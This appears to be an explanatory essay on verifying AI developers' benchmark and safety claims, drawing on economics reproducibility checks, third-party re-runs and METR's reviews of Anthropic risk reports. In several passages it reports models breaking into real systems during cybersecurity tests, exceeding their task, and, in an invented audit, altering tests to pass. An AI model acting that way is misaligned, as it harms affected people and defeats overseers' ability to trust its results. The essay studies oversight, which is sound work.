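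A government institute or testing company that already had access to an unreleased model could re-run the evaluations behind a developer's scores in the same way. But it would probably depend on the developer for that access, and might worry about losing it after an unwelcome report.

### An agency inside the data centre

The Certification Agency for Scientific Code and Data (cascad) runs reproduction checks as a permanent service, which saves the time of finding a new volunteer for every dataset. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded it in 2019 as a non-profit laboratory, with money from France's national research centre and several universities. It employs full-time engineers and part-time graduate students.

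Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* describes a procedure much like the one the Association's lab uses. The checker rebuilds the authors' computing environment with the same software versions, runs all the code, and compares every number and curve with the manuscript. When the agency cascad checks a paper for a journal, it reports its findings and the data editor decides whether the paper passes, because cascad may not know the standards of the field. Cascad promises its best efforts but accepts no liability if a result later does not reproduce.

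For restricted data, cascad works with CASD, a French secure data centre that holds records from 378 sources, including the national statistics institute, the central bank and government ministries. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* explains that the centre sets up a temporary virtual machine containing the authors' code and the confidential data. The cascad employee who uses it is accredited by the Comité du Secret Statistique, the French committee on statistical confidentiality, and loses access when the check ends. For security, CASD keeps this machine separate from the one used for the research, which should also expose code that works only because of files left in the authors' workspace.

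The check takes at most four weeks. cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the secure environment the first time a project needs one and charges €2,000 for each later certification. The author receives a certificate stating that the code and the confidential data produce the tables and figures. It does not cover whether the method was sensible or the records were accurate.

By 2024, cascad had done about 80 verifications for journals of the American Economic Association and the Royal Economic Society, many of them on data that the authors could share. CASD counts more than 30 certifications on its own data since the pilot but does not report how many attempts failed. Both counts are small for a service that has existed since 2019, and neither gives a failure rate for research on restricted data.

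The Association first used cascad for a paper that needed restricted French data. One such paper was Paul Piveteau's study of French exporters. The customs agency had given Piveteau his data privately, and CASD's copy was slightly different. The numbers could not be expected to match exactly, so the check tested whether the findings held in CASD's version, which the paper's appendix describes. An outsider who tests a later version of an AI model could not expect an exact match either.

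A shared agency is also cheaper. Pérignon cites 134 articles that used CASD data, in 91 journals. Without cascad, each journal would have had to go through a long accreditation process to check one or two papers. He also cites an estimate, from a paper he co-wrote, that checks would cost $330 a paper if 12 leading economics journals shared one team, compared with $763 if each had its own. As a co-founder of cascad, he has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible because accreditation alone is a large fixed cost.

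For a secret model, an agency's staff could work inside the developer's systems with temporary access. But CASD has no stake in whether a particular economist's result holds up. A developer would have written the report and would own the data centre, so it would control the machine on which the agency checked the reported score.

Even with a neutral host, readers have to trust the agency's account of what it did. Vilhuber complains that readers usually cannot tell whether the agency's staff had help from the authors, changed the code or had an internet connection during the run. He and his colleagues are developing TRACE, a format in which the organisation that ran the code publishes a signed record of the files before and after each step. Some central banks and the World Bank are building it into their systems. The organisation vouches only that it followed its own procedure, and readers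 still have to decide whether to trust the organisation.

### A record signed by the processor

The processor itself can sign the record. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter it. Li wants authors to run their own packages in such an environment, instead of having the journal re-run them. For the job-training paper, this would work as follows.

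1. The authors put their code and all the software it needs into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different machines.
2. They rent a protected virtual machine from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Google, and load the container and the survey data.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the code would change the hash.
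4. The program runs and prints 1,200, and a hash of this output goes into the record.
5. The processor signs the record with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
6. The journal checks the signature against the chip maker's public certificates, and checks that the hash matches the code the authors deposited. This takes milliseconds, and any reader can repeat it.

Li tested the idea on published packages from *Management Science* with a team of high school students who had never used the technology. The average package cost $1.80 to run on Google's cloud and $1.35 on Microsoft's, plus up to 30 cents for storage, and the protection added 7–12% to the time and computing resources. Li reports that 68% of packages ran on the first attempt on Google's cloud and 95% on Microsoft's, but his list of individual runs shows 15 of 20 (75%) and 10 of 14 (71%). He attributes the failures mostly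 to missing software or data.

These prices are a tiny fraction of what the American Economic Association spends per article, but they cover only computing. Most of a data editor's work is reading, debugging and writing to authors. Li would leave the debugging to the authors, who know the code best, but much of the other work would still need a person. The pilot also used only public packages, so it did not test the method on restricted data. A pension fund that requires researchers to visit in person may not allow its records on a rented machine, however well the processor protects them.

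A valid signature proves that this code produced this output and that nobody altered either afterwards. Like an ordinary re-run, it does not prove that the input was genuine or that the code follows the method described in the paper. The processor would also sign a result computed from data on invented workers. Li acknowledges that the signature does not verify the method, and suggests having an AI model compare the code with the paper.

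His argument about fraud is less convincing. He calculates that almost any penalty would deter cheating, because a manipulated package would almost never get a valid signature. This is reasonable for authors who might change a number after the run, but not for those who change the data before it. When the data are restricted, the provider can offer a partial remedy. If the pension fund published a hash of the file it supplied, and the signed record included a hash of the file the program read, a reader could confirm that the two files were the same.

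Researchers have also found ways to attack this hardware, for instance by inferring secrets from how long a calculation takes. Li replies that an economist who wanted to cheat could far more easily prepare a clean set of files for a data editor than break a processor's security. He recommends rented machines over the authors' own, because authors could tamper with hardware they control.

### Signed scores for secret models

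Trusted execution environments suit AI evaluations in one respect, because they can protect both the developer's and the auditor's secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted questions and grading code. Neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the questions and the code. People who later use the model can get evidence that its hash matches that of the model the auditor tested, which would settle which version the score belongs to.

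Their prototype ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a graphics processor, and was about a hundred times slower. Newer hardware has removed much of this extra cost and delay. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of Nvidia's protected mode at under 7% for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection across several linked processors, which the largest models need. *Attestable Audit* (2026) sets out a design for such hardware that keeps a model's weights secret but lets outsiders inspect all the software that serves the model.

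Who owns the hardware matters more for AI evaluations than for economics. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, chip makers have kept the overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. That is tolerable when a cloud company with no stake in the result runs the machines. A developer that tested its own model in its own data centre would have a stake in the score and physical access to the processors, so the test should run on someone else's hardware. Because each signature covers a single run, a developer could also repeat a test and publish only the best score, unless every run was recorded in a public log.

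## What outside re-runs of developers' AI scores have found

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can check some of its scores without a secure data centre or a signed record. Anyone can pay for access, run a benchmark on the model and compare the result with the developer's figure. A few organisations do this regularly. Their scores have closely matched the developers' on a simple question-and-answer test, but on harder tests the headline figures have sometimes differed widely, mostly because the two sides tested different things under the same name.

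### Eight scores on one science test

The broadest comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research group. It compared the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond with the score from its own runs for one model from each of eight developers. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
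|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is probably rare. Mistral had not published a score, so its row uses a third-party figure that the company endorsed. The developers reported the other seven scores themselves.

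The comparison could have missed a modest inflation. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a reported score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significantly different. A developer that gained two points by publishing the best of several runs would have passed easily. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This weakly suggests inflation, but by an amount too small to matter to most customers.

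The statistical test may also miss real discrepancies. A standard error of 2 to 3 points is about the variation expected from the choice of the benchmark's 198 questions. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so this variation can't explain a gap between their scores.

Meta's row in the table shows how little one benchmark can establish about a developer's other scores. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model. Meta denied it, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest excess in the table but still passes. Its GPQA score may have been honest and the fudging confined to other tests.

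Epoch covered only one model per developer, all released between 2023 and 2025. GPQA Diamond scores are also relatively easy to reproduce, because the test needs little more than a prompt and the questions. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it couldn't distinguish the differences from chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test for agents, changing the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11%.

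### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known discrepancy concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of them, when no model on the market solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch then ran it and got about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats this gap as a reason to examine such benchmark claims closely.

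Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, it may have let the model compute for longer, or the problems may have been different, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. The difference in problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the earlier set means 45 correct answers. If the later set included those 45 problems, o3 would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or about 16%, even if it failed all the others.

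The other two reasons have more support. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the results OpenAI published that month also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana reports. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model. So OpenAI probably did get the 25%, but with a system that customers could not buy.

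Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs and, unlike a data editor, could not require an explanation from OpenAI, so it could only list ways the two sets of runs might have differed.

Epoch's independence also has limits. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. OpenAI can see all of these problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch planned to hold back so that it could test models on problems whose answers no developer had. Epoch may publish results for any model, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems, so a third party can't easily check Epoch's work.

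Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch fixed 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors. A faithful re-run of the old version would have confirmed scores that rested partly on faulty questions or answers.

Epoch made two smaller corrections that January. One fixed a fault in the grader, and Epoch could re-grade the answers stored in its run log without running the models again. The other fixed an error in a problem, so Epoch had to run the models again on the corrected version.

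An outside score can also be too low. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 hardest private problems in July 2025, errors in the connection to xAI's service affected eight of them, and Epoch generally counted such failures as wrong answers. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. Solving all eight is very unlikely for problems this hard, but a developer who disputes an outsider's lower score may sometimes be right.

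### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how few actions it needs.

The ARC Prize Foundation had run Astra itself and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested the model with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

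| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An outsider therefore reproduced OpenAI's 99.9% score, and a data editor would pass it. Changing the harness is closer to a robustness check, and the score held up much less well when the harness changed.

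Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness shows how models compare on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Neither harness is the correct one, but a customer would care more about the adapter result, since any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize now reports both results.

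Checking a score like this costs far more than running an economist's code. The adapter run that reached 99.9% cost $18,817, about as much as the American Economic Association spends checking 20 articles. ARC Prize's listed costs for all twelve runs total about $359,000, close to what the Association spent on its whole data editor project in 2025.

### Figures that moved after publication

Several other numbers in OpenAI's announcement changed within a day or so. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page.

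| Figure | First version | Later on 3 September | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Some edits made Astra look better against its rivals, but others did not. For example, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a healthcare test, and Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might reverse the change to Sol's score, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy.

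OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, also thought late changes were normal, because developers are often still adjusting the model and its settings in the days before a launch.

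Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious, telling Forlini that a company can quickly re-run a test under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also complained that Astra's system card gives barely any detail on the hallucination test, not even the number of items.

That omission makes OpenAI's explanation harder to judge. On a test with 200 items, the difference between two independent runs with rates of 4.2% and 2% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a gap of 2.2 points could easily be noise. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and noise would be a very poor explanation. Noise is doubtful at either size, though, because Sol's rate fell in the same update as Astra's and both later returned to exactly their original values. It looks more as if OpenAI swapped in results from a different set-up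 and then swapped them back, perhaps for good reasons, but only OpenAI knows what differed.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published figure matches ARC Prize's result at high effort. OpenAI's page carries a disclaimer that scores are the maximum at any effort level. Picking the best of six scores added little here because the adapter scores are all within about three points of each other, whereas scores with the standard harness range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

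After the launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on Astra. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the company's overall index, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's knowledge test, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. OpenAI's test also showed a large fall, from 12.2% to 4.2%. But because Artificial Analysis used a different set of questions, its test is a replication and can't show whether OpenAI's 4.2% figure was correct for OpenAI's own test.

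### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

All these outside scores measure capabilities, such as answering science questions or playing games. Evaluation reports also contain safety results, but outsiders can repeat few of them.

| What the developer reports | Who can test it | What outsiders have done |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | Anyone who can pay for access to the model | Epoch re-ran GPQA Diamond |
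| Score on a benchmark with secret questions | Mainly the organisation that holds the questions | Epoch and ARC Prize ran their own tests |
| Score on the developer's internal test | The developer | Artificial Analysis ran a different test of hallucination |
| Dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off | Testers to whom the developer gives special access | The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests |
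| Argument that the overall risk is low | Reviewers to whom the developer shows its evidence | METR reviewed Anthropic's argument |

When the questions are secret, a developer can also run the model and have an outsider grade the answers. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath, and Epoch graded 16 sets of its answers. This protects against lenient grading, but Epoch had to trust the answers OpenAI supplied.

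Government institutes can get access that ordinary customers can't. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The Institute was running its own evaluation, so its finding neither confirms nor contradicts a score Anthropic had published, though it was arguably more useful than a matching score would have been.

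A developer can discover its own mistakes while preparing records for an outsider to review. In July 2026, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Similarly, Seibold found an error in his own paper while preparing its replication package.

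### METR's review of a safety argument

Some of the most important statements in developers' reports are not scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through eight main claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. One claim is that the models probably can't do much harm covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without Anthropic having noticed, partly because of its experience with earlier models. For these claims, a checker has no table to compare with the results of a re-run.

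METR's staff examined the evidence and reasoning instead. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and training that Anthropic relied on. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

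This kind of review can show that a conclusion is right for the wrong reasons, which no re-run could. It can also correct a misleading impression created by selective publication. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they did not repeat the tests behind the report, so they would have reasoned from a miscalculated score without knowing it.

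Other METR reviews have drawn on more evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, using non-public material from Anthropic and its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the text. This resembles a data editor's conditional acceptance, except that Anthropic had already published the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

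Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that Anthropic began that month to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Greater access also meant that more of the evidence stayed confidential. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted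 to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves, much as with a certificate from a secure data centre, but METR was certifying a judgement, and it said much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges says that METR has too few staff, that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and that it is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

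METR has published criticisms, which suggests that it doesn't simply endorse what it is shown. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer, because a data editor can hold back a paper until the authors respond, while METR can only publish its objections and hope that Anthropic acts on them.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks talk of verification is premature for a more basic reason. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that the field has no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A reviewer of a risk report first has to decide what evidence would count against it, whereas the clerk who re-runs the job-training paper already knows that the answer should be 1,200.

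## How a data editor's check could work for an AI evaluation report

A benchmark score, unlike an argument about risk, comes from a calculation. An outsider could check it at three levels: by recomputing it from the run log, regrading a sample of the model's answers, and rerunning part of the test on the same version of the model.

### An invented score of 62.0%

In this invented example, a developer reports that its new model succeeds in 62.0% of attempts at a set of programming tasks. The developer scheduled 2,080 attempts, four at each of 520 tasks. Of these, 1,240 succeeded, 760 failed, and 80 ended in what the developer classed as infrastructure errors, such as a lost connection. The developer dropped the 80 and divided 1,240 by the remaining 2,000, but its report gives only the percentage.

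Developers sometimes leave out benchmark tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but OpenAI has reported scores on 477 of them, and Anthropic once used 489.

At the first level, the checker needs only the log, which should have a row for every scheduled attempt. She finds the 80 errors and calculates that the score would be 59.6% (1,240/2,080) if all of them counted as failures and 63.5% (1,320/2,080) if all of them counted as successes. The right score depends on what went wrong, which the error messages may show. If the developer's network failed for an hour, the lost attempts are no evidence about the model, and 62.0% is a fair estimate. If the model's own programs used up all the memory, the crashes are the model's failures, and 59.6% is fairer. The checker should also look at which tasks lost attempts. If the 80 errors are all four attempts at the same 20 tasks, the score covers only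 500 tasks, and the missing ones may have been the hardest.

In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026), a study of AI-written plans for testing chip designs, the researchers keep every scheduled attempt in the denominator even when the infrastructure fails, and they record the incident. Under that rule, the headline figure would be 59.6%. A developer could add that the figure is 62.0% without the 80 errors, so that readers could judge for themselves.

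The log also shows arithmetic mistakes and scores that count a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded, and it can show that a number came from the wrong run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, recommends asking which run produced a reported number, not just whether the number appears somewhere in the files. A developer that tested six versions of a model will have many percentages in its files, and 62.0% could have come from any of the six versions.

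At the second level, the checker regrades some of the answers. She needs the stored answers, the tests that decide whether an answer passes, and the grader. Suppose she draws 200 of the 1,240 successes at random and finds that in 10 of them the model had altered the tests instead of fixing the program. That 5% rate suggests about 62 false successes in total. Removing them lowers the score to 58.9% of the 2,000 graded attempts, or 56.6% of the 2,080 scheduled ones, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. She should also sample the failures, since a grader can reject correct answers.

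The data editor has to choose the sample herself, after the developer has handed over a fixed copy of the log. Otherwise the developer could alter the attempts before she reads them.

An AI model could do some of this grading, as long as whoever checks the report interprets the model's verdicts carefully. The automated checker in *Beyond fabrication* certified 23% of the claims in a test sample, and over 90% of those certifications were right. Most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable to a run, so *Beyond fabrication* advises sending such claims to a person rather than counting them as failures.

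At the third level, the checker reruns part of the test, which requires the same model version, harness and settings. Suppose she picks 130 of the 520 tasks at random and has the model try each four times. She should compare the result with the original score on those 130 tasks, because the full set may be easier or harder than her sample. If the success rate is around 62%, the difference between the two runs has a standard error of at most √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38/520), or about 3 percentage points. A fall from 62% to 49% would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that the developer had tested another version, used settings it did not report, or picked the best of several runs.

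| Level | Access the checker needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Run log, list of scheduled attempts | Dropped attempts, wrong arithmetic, mislabelled metric | Wrong grades, invented answers |
| Re-grade a sample | Stored answers, tests, grader | Lenient or broken grader, cheating by the model | Invented answers, wrong model version |
| Re-run a subset | Same model version, harness, settings, computing time | Wrong version, unreported settings, a lucky run | Small errors, a poor test |

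A more expensive check can miss an error that a simpler one finds. The checker can find the 2.4-point gap between 62.0% and 59.6% by counting rows in the log. She could easily miss it if she re-ran the tasks, even all 520 of them, because the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of up to 1.5 points.

### What the package would contain

Very few published scores come with enough detail for the third level. Reuel and colleagues defined the minimal fields for a re-run as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. If the model worked as an agent, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They looked for these fields in public records covering 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one field, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits.

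For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where both the developer and a third party had reported results, the third parties' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' had none. Some of the missing details may be in system cards or blog posts, since many of the records came from leaderboards and volunteers. But a reader who has to search another document for the temperature setting is in much the same position as an economist whose replication package has no README.

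Gaps in the reported settings also make disagreements between scores hard to interpret. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They did not allow for random variation, so some of these differences may be noise, and nobody can tell which without the settings.

*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard machine-readable file for describing an evaluation. The file lists the input data, the output, the model or code that produced it, the computing environment, the metrics with their values, and any subtasks. One file can define the test, and each developer can submit a second file with its own model and results. Software can then check whether a submission has everything the test requires.

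The team tried the format on five benchmark papers. An agent wrote the descriptions from the papers, and an agent then wrote new evaluation code using only the descriptions. Experts judged that the coding agent had implemented 97.1% of the metrics correctly, compared with 90% when it worked from the papers. The whole difference came from one benchmark of brain scans. The team reproduced only one model's results per paper, with up to three prompts from a person. The experiment is good evidence that such a description can be complete enough to work from, but it is too small to show how often that happens.

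Benjelloun and colleagues want to replace the original code with descriptions like these, because old code breaks. A checker would do better to have both the code and the description. Writing new code from a description can reveal that the original code differs from the description, as the Institute for Replication's rewrites did in economics. But if the two versions give different scores, she needs the original to find out why. The agents in this experiment sometimes swapped a complicated metric for a simpler one.

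Taken together, these proposals and the economists' rules suggest a package along the following lines.

| Part of the package | What it should include |
|---|---|
| README | Which run and which command produced each reported score |
| Plan | Tasks, number of attempts, and the rule for errors, all fixed before the run |
| Run log | One row per scheduled attempt, including those that crashed |
| Stored answers | The model's output, and its actions if it worked as an agent |
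| Tests and grader | The code, and the exact version of any grading model |
| Harness and settings | Code, prompts, temperature, tools, limits on time and length |
| Model | An identifier for the exact version, and how a checker can get access |
| Other runs | How many times the developer ran the test, and why it chose this run |
| Corrections | A dated entry for every change to a reported number |

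The checker needs the plan and the list of other runs because a re-run cannot uncover results that the developer left out. None of the records that Reuel and colleagues examined linked to a preregistered plan. The developer would have to keep some material confidential, especially secret test questions and dangerous answers, but could share it with the checker alone, as economists do with restricted data.

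In the invented example, an entry in the record of corrections might read: "14 March: score changed from 62.0% to 59.6%. We had excluded 80 attempts that ended in errors. The run is the same." With entries like this for GPT-6 Astra, nobody would have had to compare archived copies of OpenAI's page. Each entry should name the run, so that readers can tell a corrected calculation from a new test.

Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest publishing a simple status alongside the results. For a recomputed metric, the options are "similar enough", "questionably different", "definitely different" and "unavailable", with "unavailable" as the default. The default is useful because a developer that supplies nothing still gets a visible label.

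### Objections to the comparison with journals

The first two levels depend on records that the developer wrote, so they are weak against deliberate fraud. A developer may gain customers worth billions of dollars by misreporting a score, far more than the publication an economist may gain by misreporting a coefficient. It also has the staff to make a false log look convincing.

One remedy is a second record that the developer does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking a log's completeness against a record that the agent did not write, and checking the log's signatures against keys held by another party. If a cloud company ran the invented test, its usage records should show about 2,080 sessions. Twice as many would suggest an unreported run. This comparison still cannot reveal events missing from both records. Signed execution and a re-run on someone else's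 hardware would make fraud even harder.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term "treaty-grade verification" for checks that would be reliable even if the audited company took every opportunity to deceive. No journal has come close to that standard. Journals' checks are still useful because honest mistakes are common, even among economists who know that others can inspect their code. AI developers work faster and rarely face such scrutiny, so they probably make at least as many mistakes.

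A higher score doesn't always benefit the developer, either. If the 520 tasks tested whether a model could break into computers, a low score would help the developer justify a release. Counting the 80 errors as failures would then favour the developer, and it would be more cautious to run those tasks again or quote the upper figure of 63.5%. The plan should therefore set the rule for errors before anyone knows the result. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, evaluation teams need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

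A model's answers vary, so a re-run may not match the original score exactly, but this affects only the third level. Recomputing a score from a log is as exact as re-running a regression, and so is re-grading if the grader is an ordinary program. Before a re-run, the checker and the developer can agree on a tolerance. A score averaged over hundreds of attempts is fairly stable, so the tolerance need not be very wide. Confirming how a model behaves on one particular question is much harder. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) calculates that if 30 repeats all give the same decision, the true rate of different decisions could still be as high as about 11%. Lowering that limit to 2.4% would take 157 repeats that all give the same decision.

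A developer may also retire a model within a year or two, after which nobody outside the company can re-run anything. The first two levels still work if the records survive, and a checker can do the third while the model is available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that reproducibility for closed models depends on logs, prompts and metadata, since outsiders don't have the weights. If another company's model graded the answers and that company retires it, the checker will need people or a different model to grade them again, and should expect some disagreement with the original grades.

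The check needs the evaluation log as well as a description of the test. Developers that sign the EU code promise to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. In the invented example, someone who had a description reporting 62.0% but not the log could not find the 80 dropped attempts.

The hardest objection to answer is that a check can faithfully reproduce the results of a poor test. If the 520 tasks were too easy, or the model had seen them in training, the report could pass all three levels of checking even though its score was meaningless. Data editors have the same limitation and leave such questions to referees, but most AI evaluation reports have no referees. The best reply is that the package helps others do the referees' job. Somebody who reads 200 stored answers will notice tasks with faulty instructions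 or wrong solutions, and Epoch could find the errors in FrontierMath only because it had the problems. Checkers can also avoid overstating what they checked. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that a finding apply only to the uses and conditions in the verification record, and never to a developer or a model family in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds an expiry date for any finding that nobody renews.

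### Who could insist on a check

A data editor can hold back a paper until its code works. An AI developer publishes its own evaluation report, usually on the day it releases the model, so the power to insist on a check has to come from somewhere other than a journal. Three sets of rules are the obvious candidates, but none of them requires anyone to re-run a developer's results.

| Rules | Outside check required | Must anyone re-run the developer's results? |
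|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of compliance, from 2028 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | None, but developers must describe how they use third parties | No |
| EU code of practice | Tests by independent evaluators, with exceptions | No, but a successful re-run is one way to show that a test is reproducible |

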